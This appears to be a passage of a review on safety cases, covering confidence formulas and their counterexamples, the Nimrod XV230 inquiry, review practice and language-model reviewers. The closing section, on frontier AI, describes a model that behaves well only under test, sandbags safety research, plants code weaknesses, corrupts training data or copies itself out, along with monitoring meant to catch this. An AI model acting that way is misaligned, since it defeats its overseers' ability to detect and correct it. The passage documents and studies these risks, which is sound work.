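Looking for challenges this early is probably the method's greatest strength, because a developer who finds a missing hazard during design can still choose a different material for the pump. The claim that engineers need no new notation is less convincing, because the example uses GSN's symbols for challenges, the assurance claim points from 2011, and a similar marker for operational arguments that Hawkins and two colleagues introduced only in 2024. Hawkins has tried the method only on this simple example, and plans to have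 independent developers test it on more complex ones.

The example also shows how easily fixing an omission can seem to settle a challenge. The confidence argument for the hazard log relies on qualified people having followed a rigorous process with a thorough review. But that process missed allergic reactions, a hazard already known from earlier pumps. Adding the hazard corrects the log but doesn't explain why the process missed it. An assessor should ask for that explanation before accepting the process as evidence that the rest of the log is complete.

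## Tests of formulas for confidence in an argument

An outline of a safety argument lists the claims that the verdict depends on, and an assessor can state a confidence in each one. Many researchers have proposed formulas that combine these figures into a single confidence that the system is safe. Even for an argument with three claims, reasonable formulas can disagree by more than 40 percentage points.

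Suppose a verdict rests on ten steps, all of which must be right, and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the steps are independent, the confidence that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or 60%. If the assessor doesn't know how the steps are related, they can add up the doubts instead. Ten doubts of 5% come to 50%, so the confidence is at least 50%. Writing c for the confidence in a step and d for the doubt, the two rules are:

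Product: c1 × c2 × … × cn

Sum of doubts: 1 − (d1 + d2 + … + dn)

Adding the doubts requires no assumption about dependence, because the chance that at least one step is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. It equals that sum only if no two steps can be wrong together. If all ten steps are wrong in exactly the same circumstances, the confidence is 95%. With twenty such steps, the product is 36%, but the doubts add up to 100%, so adding them guarantees no confidence above zero. Both rules assume that the steps are enough to establish the verdict.

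Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these two rules for Assurance 2.0. They no longer recommend them for general use, because the results are always very low for a large argument and hardly depend on its content. They now choose a rule according to how the subclaims support the claim above them. The table shows the results of their rules for three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

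| How the subclaims support the claim | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, relationship unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the second and third once the earlier ones hold | 76% |
| Each covers separate circumstances | Average, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
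| Each supports the whole claim, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of rule for combining confidences affects the result more than changing one of the confidences by a few points. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes an argument that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. It has three subclaims, about detecting an attack, revising the safety case and switching the system off, with confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%. Adding the doubts gives an overall confidence of zero, because they total more than 100%, while multiplying the confidences gives 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the later subclaims assume that the earlier ones hold, so the product is exactly right here.

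### Keeping ignorance apart from disbelief

Some methods build a belief network directly from the argument diagram. In one by Denney, Pai and Habli (2011), each source of uncertainty has a node with a scale from very low to very high confidence, and confidence in each claim is a weighted average of the nodes that support it.

Others object that a single probability can't distinguish no evidence from strong evidence on both sides. Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor divide 100% of belief into a part for the claim, a part against it and a part left uncommitted. In 2013, Ayoub and three colleagues used the theory to combine evidence from a fault tree and a set of tests that support the same claim.

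| | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Tests | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Combined | 81% | 11% | 7% |

The calculation multiplies each part of the first row by each part of the second. In 19% of the total, one source is for the claim and the other is against it, and the rule discards this share. In 66%, at least one source is for the claim and neither is against it. Dividing this 66% by the 81% that remains after the discard gives the combined figure for the claim, which is also 81%. The rule assumes that the sources are independent. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, partly because they disagree about what to do with the conflicting share.

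Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, uses the same three parts and adds a base rate, the probability to assume when there is no evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, explain how to calculate the three parts from counts of observations. With r observations in favour and s against, the belief is r / (r + s + 2), the disbelief is s / (r + s + 2) and the rest is uncommitted. A person with no observations is 100% uncommitted. A person with 49 on each side has 49% belief, 49% disbelief and 2% uncommitted. With a base rate of one half, both would give the claim a probability of 50%, but only the first person is likely to change their mind after a few more observations.

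### Twelve proposals and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals from 15 papers in a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version in *Safety Science*, 2017). Five of the proposals used belief networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used a weighted average.

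They first tried to reproduce each proposal's own worked example. Sometimes this meant finding missing settings by trial and error or asking the proposal's researchers which version of a formula they had used. They then changed the example so that any sensible person's confidence would change a lot, or not at all, and recalculated. They kept the original weights and rules wherever they could, so that nobody could easily blame a strange result on misuse of the method.

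One of their counterexamples starts from Ayoub and colleagues' argument about two hazards. A formal proof that the designers have eliminated the first hazard has 80% support, and the claim about the second has 81% support from the fault tree and tests. The method averages the two figures with equal weights. Its inventors seem to accept an argument if the support is much larger than the uncommitted part.

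Graydon and Holloway increased the number of hazards to 21, with a separate proof for each of the first 20. Support for the claim that the developers had dealt with all 21 was 80.1%. They then supposed that someone had typed the wrong premises into the proof tool for hazard 20, which made its proof worthless, and cut the support for the claim about that hazard to 5%. Total support fell only to 76.5%, so the argument would still pass. In another variant, operating records showed the last hazard occurring far more often than the limit allowed, and total support was 77.7%. Because the total is an average of 21 figures, no single hazard can change it by more than 5 percentage points, even though one neglected hazard can cause an accident. Six of the 12 proposals could hide missing or contrary evidence in this way.

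They also merged the first 19 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and report that support drops from 76.5% to 7.9%, which would make the argument unacceptable. But the 7.9% seems to come from adding the scores of the three remaining hazards and dividing by 21. Dividing by three gives 55.5%, with only 7.5% uncommitted, so the argument would apparently still pass. The counterexample is therefore weaker than reported, although relabelling the hazards still shouldn't lower the score by 21 percentage points.

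Another counterexample uses a belief-network method published in 2012 by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng. The argument in its worked example is that a system is safe because the developers have eliminated hazards A and B. With the original 85% confidence that the search for hazards was complete, the method gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the search. Raising it to 99.9% gave 90.0% confidence in safety. Lowering it to 0.1% gave 86.4%, so someone almost certain that the developers had missed a hazard would still get a favourable result.

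The wording of a questionnaire can cause similar problems. One method includes the question of whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled the hazard log. Graydon and Holloway gave the hypothetical example of two engineers with a long record of incompetence. The answer would still be a confident "yes", because that record is information about their competence.

They found counterexamples to nine of the 12 proposals. Two of the others had no worked example they could reproduce, and the example for the last was unsuitable for modification. The lack of counterexamples to these three proposals is therefore no evidence that the proposals work.

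### The evidence offered for the formulas

Only two of the 12 proposals came with empirical evidence. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge small arguments, and compared their answers with the results of a formula. The two typically differed by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on the rating scale. When the students judged the same argument twice, their own answers differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps, so the formula reproduced their answers about as well as they did. But the researchers had used the same data to tune the formula, and students may judge arguments badly.

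The other evidence was a survey by Nair and colleagues, in which 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a method. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway object that the experts had no data on accuracy to support an opinion and may have wanted to please the researchers.

They concluded that nobody should rely on such formulas when deciding whether to put a critical system into service until there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. They didn't claim the underlying theories of probability were wrong. They also accepted that a formula with some absurd results might still do better on average than the alternatives, but said only experiments or historical studies could show this.

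Researchers could test these formulas by checking whether different people give similar scores to the same argument, and whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores. The most useful test would be whether systems whose arguments get low scores have more accidents. That would be difficult, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

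One could reply that unaided engineering judgement hasn't passed these tests either. Graydon and Holloway answer that readers may trust a precise-looking number more than an equally untested opinion.

### A belief network built to pass

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, designed a method with these counterexamples in mind. They argue that earlier belief networks failed because people had to supply the probability that a conclusion is true when one of its premises is false. Nobody can estimate this reliably, and a guess that is too high keeps confidence high even when a crucial premise fails. Their network sets that probability to zero, so it calculates a lower limit for the belief in each conclusion. They tested it on four of the NASA counterexamples, and the results included the following.

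| Case | Lower limit of belief that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 2 hazards, all evidence present | 81% |
| 20 hazards, all evidence present | 56% |
| 2 hazards, evidence for one missing | 8% |
| 20 hazards, evidence for one missing | 5.7% |
| 20 hazards, hazard search distrusted | 6.3% |

The method clearly handles the counterexamples about missing evidence and the hazard search, but it deals less well with how hazards are labelled. Nešić and colleagues compared 2 hazards with 20 only when evidence was missing, and both results were close to zero. With all the evidence present, confidence falls from 81% with 2 hazards to 56% with 20. They consider this realistic because each hazard adds some uncertainty, but confidence would also fall if someone merely divided the same dangerous states into more hazards.

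Each extra hazard lowers the figure by about 2% of its value. At that rate, a system with 100 hazards and good evidence for every one would score about 11%, hardly more than the two-hazard system with evidence missing. Nešić and colleagues therefore say that the acceptance threshold must depend on the system's complexity, and leave setting it to future work.

They also say their results strongly indicate that the calculation is sound. That claim is too strong, because they tested the method on the same cases they built it to handle. They compared the figures with what Graydon and Holloway expected, not with how any real system performed.

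### Judging the logic before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples can't arise in Assurance 2.0, because people calculate confidence only after they have resolved the defeaters and judged the argument sound. A claim with 5% support would fail that check, so the developers would have to repair the case before anyone calculated a total.

This is a good procedure, but it leaves the formula unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for separate hazards is still a weighted average, so it can hide a claim that people accepted with some hesitation. If one of 20 equally weighted claims has 70% confidence and the others have 95%, the average is 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that calculating confidence helps to reveal such weak claims, but a reader would have to look at the individual figures to find this one.

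The average also usually isn't the figure a safety case needs. In the example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, and the confidences are 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%, which is right if only one of these circumstances will ever arise. But a plant may meet all three during its lifetime, and confidence that it will handle all three cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the individual confidences.

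In an example about the labelling of hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument with two claims, held with 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, because hazards usually divide naturally and splitting a claim should change the confidence in each part. Their own formula offers a simpler answer, since the result stays at 72.5% if the ten new claims share the weight of the old one.

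Their answer on the hazard search is the most convincing. They treat "the list of hazards is complete" as a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it. In the example from 2012, their method gives 76.5% at the original setting and 89.9% when the assessor is almost certain that the list is complete. If confidence in the list were 0.1%, the result would be 0.09%, although they would have rejected the argument by then. Like Nešić and colleagues, they support their method with worked examples rather than records of real systems.

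### Partial objections and uncertain steps

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) notes that in qualitative methods, a defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. But an engineer might think there is only a 30% chance that the log file will ever fill the shutdown computer's disk. In 2025, Herd, Kelly and three colleagues proposed a way to include defeaters in subjective-logic arguments. *Certus* (2025), which presents a language for calculating confidence, also lets a defeater be partly credible. Before it calculates anything, the software checks the user's formulas against 12 rules for how defeaters should behave.

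Partial defeaters alone don't resolve the NASA counterexamples. A defeater can reduce confidence in one hazard claim, but if the next formula averages that claim with 20 others, overall confidence barely changes. Checking that a formula follows rules also can't show that a defeater lowers confidence by the right amount.

In a 2026 paper, Herd and colleagues extended subjective logic to the links of an argument. Each link has two opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if it is false. In their worked example, a true premise gives 95% belief in the conclusion and leaves 5% uncommitted, while a false premise gives complete disbelief. Even when every piece of evidence has full belief, the top claim has only 86% belief, with 14% uncommitted, because each link adds uncertainty. With more mixed evidence, the top claim has 74% belief, 5% disbelief and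 21% uncommitted.

They didn't test their rules on the NASA counterexamples, but the rules suggest how some would turn out. The rules multiply the opinions on claims that are all necessary, so complete disbelief in one hazard claim would produce complete disbelief in the top claim. Complete disbelief that the hazard search was complete would have the same effect if the argument included that as a necessary claim. Splitting one hazard into many would still lower the result, as it does whenever opinions are multiplied.

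Conflicting evidence for a single claim remains a problem. To combine independent evidence, Herd and colleagues use a formula that Graydon and Holloway had already tested as part of a 2015 method by Duan and colleagues. Graydon and Holloway combined a proof about the software, which gave 95% belief in the claim, with a failed test, which gave 95% disbelief. The formula returned 49% belief and 49% disbelief. Adding a favourable code inspection with 60% belief raised the combined belief to 51%. An engineer should find out why the test failed instead of letting a weak inspection outweigh it.

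Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments often break the assumption of independence, for example when several measurements use the same dataset. They invented the opinions in their example to illustrate the method, so there are no outcomes to compare them with.

### Uses other than acceptance

A formula can help developers find weak steps in an argument even if they don't trust its final figure. Nešić and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a small change in each input changes that figure. In the case with two hazards, the analysis identified the claim whose evidence was missing. A reader would have noticed the gap anyway in such a small argument, but the same analysis could save reviewers time in a case with thousands of claims.

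Developers can also use confidence scores to compare two versions of an argument, or to decide where less critical software needs less evidence. Such comparisons are safest when the versions have the same structure. Under Nešić and colleagues' method, adding a newly discovered hazard to the argument lowers the score, although the developers now understand the system better. A manager who rewarded rising scores would discourage people from looking for hazards.

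If acceptance depended on a score, people would also have a reason to choose rules and weights that raise it. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

A comparison can be right even when the figures compared are wrong, as a calculation by Bloomfield and Rushby shows. They used a small belief network, with probabilities they admit they made up, to ask whether developers should check that a specification is testable before testing software against it. They report that this check lowers the chance of incorrect software passing its tests from 33% to 13%. But in their own table, incorrect software never has more than a 30% chance of passing, so the 33% must be wrong. Recalculating from their tables gives 14% without the check and 8% with it. Developers who used the example to decide whether to check the specification would still have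 made the right choice, but the 33% is more than twice the correct figure.

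## How reviewers check safety cases in practice

Writing out a safety argument lets other people check it, but they still have to read it critically. The best-documented failure to do so concerns the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, concluded in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* (2009) that fuel most probably overflowed during the refuelling, collected in a bay of the aircraft and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic fire suppression.

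### How the hazard got past three organisations

Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the Nimrod review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

| Organisation | Role | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Wrote the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and gave the impression at the handover that the work was complete |
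| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Customer, and responsible for the third phase | Put a fairly junior person in charge, didn't read the manufacturer's reports carefully, and accepted them |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Sent a poorly briefed person to the main handover meeting, and signed off the reports without reading any of them |

The fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was H73 on the list. BAE Systems had left it both open and unclassified, so the two percentages in the table overlap and can't be added. The project team later rated H73 "tolerable".

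Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the Nimrod. BAE Systems answered that nobody will ever finally determine the cause, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. British and American accident investigators confirmed the main findings about the cause, although most of the wreckage had disappeared. Leaving 40% of the hazards open would have been a serious failing even if the fire had started elsewhere.

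A reader could have found this problem by counting the open hazards, without a belief network or a formal notation. But careful reading wouldn't have been enough, because the project team went through the outstanding hazards in the third phase and still underrated H73.

### The belief that the aircraft was already safe

Haddon-Cave attributes much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to expect work on the safety case to reveal any problems, and they treated it as paperwork.

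Like Thomas's test records, thirty years of flying counts as evidence only if the system hasn't changed. Engineers added more hot-air equipment to the Nimrod in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, so at the handover in 2004 the fleet had only about 15 years of experience with the combination that probably caused the fire. It was also flying more demanding operations than before.

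The record also contained warnings. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have alerted people to the danger. Like the eroded seals on the space shuttle, the damage was a reason to worry even though the aircraft had survived.

Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that nobody at the Nimrod's base had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. They were the people most likely to know about leaks and worn parts. The speech also describes the case as entirely outsourced to the manufacturer, which is slightly oversimplified because the ministry's own team gave H73 its final rating.

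### What the inquiry changed

Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases often gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that auditors tended to check the process used to write a case instead of its content. He wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but to write them in-house, make them much shorter and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.

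Haddon-Cave was also wary of diagrams. He had seen GSN charts that were yards long, and warned that complexity can be falsely comforting. A chart with "the system is safe" in its top box can also lead its authors to work backwards from that answer.

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, and rejected the new name. These figures come from *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), a regulator that the ministry set up in April 2010 after the review. The MAA's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod example. In an earlier guide for nuclear inspectors, ONR reprints Haddon-Cave's list of shortcomings and asks inspectors to look for evidence that dutyholders have learned from it.

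Publishing such lessons may not be enough. Haddon-Cave points out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints several years before the Nimrod accident. A former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

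### Leveson's criticism and the replies

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the task itself invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to make that argument tend to notice and favour the evidence that supports it. Someone trying to show that the system is unsafe would look for different evidence and interpret it differently.

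The Nimrod seems to fit this description. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Haddon-Cave agreed that safety cases had created false security in the armed forces, but he concluded from the same accident that they are invaluable when people use them properly.

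ONR's guide similarly notes that expert judgement in nuclear safety cases usually gives a "positive" answer, one that avoids further work or spending. It comments that experts using good judgement must sometimes conclude that improvements are needed to support a claim. Confirmation bias could explain why most of the answers are positive, but so could selection, because a dutyholder whose experts reach a negative conclusion will probably change the plant or drop the claim before ONR sees the safety case.

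Peter Wilkinson, who worked on Britain's offshore safety case regime and helped design Australia's offshore regulator, replied to Leveson in 2011. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts that confirmation bias matters and says this is why both countries rely on a regulator to challenge every safety case rigorously. He also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil and some other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, because she gives no source for it.

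Wilkinson refers readers to British accident figures that don't support the statement. But the figures begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime started, so they can't show whether accidents became rarer or more common when it was introduced. He also complains that Leveson neglects a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. Some companies systematically identified their own hazards for the first time when they wrote a safety case. However, the review was about perceived benefits, and it reported mixed views on safety culture and cost.

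Another reply comes from Ladkin (2014), who argues in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that any confirmation bias in safety cases would arise equally under other ways of certifying systems. An engineer who fills in a checklist for a standard also wants the system to pass. This is a fair objection to abandoning safety cases, but not a reason to worry less about the bias.

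Supporters of structured arguments, including Bloomfield and colleagues, largely accept that the judgement behind a safety case is prone to confirmation bias. Bloomfield and colleagues regard vigorous, sceptical debate as the best defence. Wilkinson's defence is similar, with the regulator as the sceptic. Both depend on the challenge taking place, and on the Nimrod project the independent adviser who was meant to provide it didn't read the reports.

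*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the choice of notation influences the structure of an argument. Researchers could test Leveson's claim more directly by asking one group of engineers to argue that a system is safe and another to argue that it is unsafe, then comparing the hazards they find.

### The four steps of a review

Reviewers need a method as well as scepticism, and the GSN standard recommends one that Tim Kelly proposed in 2007. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps, which get progressively harder.

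1. The reviewer works out what the argument is, by finding each claim and the evidence for it.
2. They check the form, looking for circular reasoning, claims without support and evidence with no clear purpose.
3. They check that the wording is complete and unambiguous enough to assess.
4. They decide whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough for the conclusion, and look for defeaters.

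In the safety case for the shutdown software, a reviewer at the second step, which requires patience, might find that no evidence supports the claim about the test oracle. They would not ask whether a log file could make the demands depend on one another until the fourth step, which requires knowledge of the plant.

Reviewers may run out of time before they reach the fourth step. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. Kelly compared finding the argument in such a case to industrial archaeology, and warned that this work can lead reviewers to make superficial comments on presentation. Authors make reviewing harder when they assume that a reviewer knows the system as well as they do. An explicit outline should help most here, because the reviewer then doesn't have to do the first step.

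### Fallacies in industrial safety cases

Some real safety cases contain flawed reasoning. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases for fallacies, which are steps that may look convincing but don't support their conclusion. It would be a fallacy, for example, to argue that a new system is safe because nobody has found anything wrong with it.

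They judged the frequency of fallacies to be significant and found that the same kinds recurred. They then drew up a classification of fallacies for developers and reviewers, and demonstrated it on the same three cases. Greenwell and colleagues published a later version in 2006.

Three cases are enough to show that industrial safety arguments can contain serious mistakes, but far too few to estimate how many do. The researchers tried the classification on cases they had already studied, so their results don't show how well the classification would work for a reviewer with an unfamiliar case. The fallacies also aren't evidence that the three systems were dangerous.

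### What practitioners say

In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) asked people who write and assess safety cases about their experience. They invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed: two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from an American federal agency and two university researchers. Each had 6 to 25 years of experience.

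The researchers sorted the answers into themes and had a colleague who hadn't created the themes apply them to the interviews independently. They then asked the participants to rate the importance of each benefit and challenge from 1 to 5.

| Benefit | Average rating | How many raised it in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Helps developers and assessors communicate | 3.86 | 7 |
| Makes the team think about safety more rigorously | 3.86 | 3 |
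| Covers new systems that have no rules yet | 3.71 | 2 |
| Is easy to understand as a diagram | 3.14 | 4 |

These averages are possible with seven answers to each question but not with nine, so two participants probably didn't return the survey. One changed answer could therefore move an average by more than half a point, and the order of the list means little.

The interviews are more informative than the ratings. A safety analyst said that writing an argument down exposed assumptions and made them ask whether there was evidence for each. Delic and colleagues had hoped for this benefit, and here someone who hadn't invented the method reported it.

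Participants considered the size of safety cases the biggest challenge, because large diagrams are hard to navigate and existing software doesn't help enough. They ranked the freedom that safety cases give manufacturers sixth of the seven challenges. Some thought this freedom was dangerous because a manufacturer could leave out an awkward subject through confirmation bias or a conflict of interest. Seven of the nine participants recommended a stronger analysis process with a wider range of people, including outside reviewers.

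The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and at safety conferences, so the sample was unlikely to include people who had given up on safety cases. The study recorded opinions about usefulness but didn't test whether a structured argument helped the assessors find more problems.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases. They most often gained confidence through peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. They preferred qualitative methods like these and had doubts about numerical ones, partly because of the extra work and partly because they didn't know whether to trust the results. Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples suggest this distrust is reasonable.

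These practitioners criticise their arguments, but mostly without calculating anything. How well a peer review works depends on who the reviewers are and how much of the case they read.

### Language models as reviewers

Several groups have tried to automate safety case reviews, since computers don't tire when checking long documents. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues made an early attempt in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, because manual reviews need expensive expertise. More recently, researchers have used language models to suggest defeaters.

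In 2025 Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could carry out the GSN standard's four review steps. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four published assurance cases from medicine, the car industry and computing. They wrote three versions of the instructions. One only described the step, another also broke the task into stages, and the third added an example of a finished review. They ran every combination of model, case, step and instructions five times, producing 960 reviews.

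Each model also graded the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The average grades all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models disagreed about which case deserved which grade. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and was negative for nine of the 12 combinations of step and instructions.

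Kappa understates agreement here because it treats grades of 3 and 4 as a complete disagreement, just like grades of 1 and 5. Even so, a developer who got a better grade from one model than from another would have no reason to believe the argument had improved.

The written comments were more useful. One case, for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, included the claim that the developers had dealt with the danger of an overdose. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that the case offered no evidence for this and suggested adding test results or clinical data.

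Some of the models' reviews also referred to parts of the argument that didn't exist. Others failed to list all the elements with duplicate labels, although the instructions asked for them and an ordinary program could find them reliably. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still have to refine the reviews.

The researchers couldn't measure what share of the real flaws the models found, or how many of the reported flaws were real, because they had no published expert reviews to compare with. Instead, one of them rated every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. On a scale where 1 is best, informativeness averaged between 2.65 and 3.65 with the simplest instructions and between 1.1 and 2.05 with the more detailed ones. The detailed instructions told the models to describe each problem and suggest a solution, and the researcher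 rated the reviews partly on whether they did so. The improvement therefore shows that the models followed the instructions, but a clear, detailed review can still miss the most serious flaw.

The cases were also much simpler than the ones that exhaust human reviewers; the largest had 76 elements. In one case, the original authors had left out the support for some claims to save space, so a model that reported the missing support would be right about the diagram but might be wrong about the full case.

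All four models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much more capable, so the error rates probably overstate the problem today. A proper comparison is still necessary. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Graydon and Lehman concluded that only further research could settle whether language models can do this kind of work.

### The missing link to accidents

None of these studies shows that better arguments make systems safer. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main earlier investigation they found relied on published literature and interviewees' accounts of their own experience. All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed GSN, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

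They add that engineers haven't measured the value of most other safety activities either. The practical question is whether an organisation would prevent more accidents by spending the money for a safety case on something else, such as following a detailed standard. They reject some of Leveson's criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write a safety case at the end of a project, but they consider confirmation bias a credible concern.

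A trial to test directly whether better safety arguments reduce fatal accidents would need thousands of systems. If 1 in 100 systems with an ordinary safety case eventually had a fatal accident, and a better argument halved that risk, researchers would need about 4,700 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. No industry has that many comparable projects, and companies won't pay to assure the same system twice.

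Habli and colleagues recommend first watching how engineers use safety cases, then testing competing explanations of how they might help or do harm. One explanation is that writing the argument makes engineers understand their system better, in which case software that writes it for them could remove the benefit. Another is that the argument helps an outside reviewer find mistakes.

Researchers could test the second explanation without waiting for accidents. They could plant flaws in a safety case, give some reviewers the original prose and others a structured outline, and count how many flaws each group finds. The same material could be used to score language models against a list of known flaws, which Yu and colleagues lacked. Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the researchers should include some that real reviewers missed, such as an unresolved fire hazard that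 somebody has rated tolerable.

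## Safety arguments for frontier AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. People use them for almost anything, including writing the code for later models, so it's hard to say which demands a test should include. Developers also worry about misalignment, where a model acts against the intentions of the people who built it or use it. Unlike the shutdown software, a misaligned model might recognise a test and behave well during it.

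Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that safety cases could help developers and governments decide whether a frontier model is safe enough. Two years later, OpenAI had adopted the term "safety case" for its own reviews, and Anthropic was publishing long arguments about the risks of its models.

### What OpenAI asks for before training

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as treating safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that making them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

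Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, as described in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a company should prepare a structured, written safety case before it starts reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run are responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take both into account. Developers should also store transcripts of their AI agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. If a model turns out to be misaligned, they should be able to trace everything they used it for, such as producing training data for other models.

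OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it goes to customers.

Giving several people a veto is a safeguard because one sceptic can stop a run, but everyone who holds a veto works for the developer. In Britain's nuclear industry, the assessor is a separate regulator. Tying performance reviews to the safety case gives managers a reason to make it persuasive as well as to write it carefully.

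### One Anthropic risk report

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) is about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding and only selected customers could try. Its main claim is that the risk of serious harm from the model's misaligned actions is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

To cause harm, the model would have to attempt something harmful and succeed. Anthropic therefore assesses separately whether the model would try and whether it could succeed, then applies the results to six "pathways" to harm. In one, the model deliberately does safety research badly. In others, it hides weaknesses in Anthropic's code, corrupts the training data of future models or copies itself to outside computers.

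| Claim | Main support | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model wouldn't attempt any of the six pathways | Experience with earlier models, checks on training, an alignment audit, monitored use by staff | Moderate |
| It couldn't have hidden consistently misaligned goals from the audit | Tests of secret-keeping and hidden reasoning | Moderate |
| Monitoring would detect the actions that most pathways require | Tests of the monitors, and the same tests of secret-keeping | Moderate |
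| The overall risk is very low | The claims above, applied to each pathway | None given |

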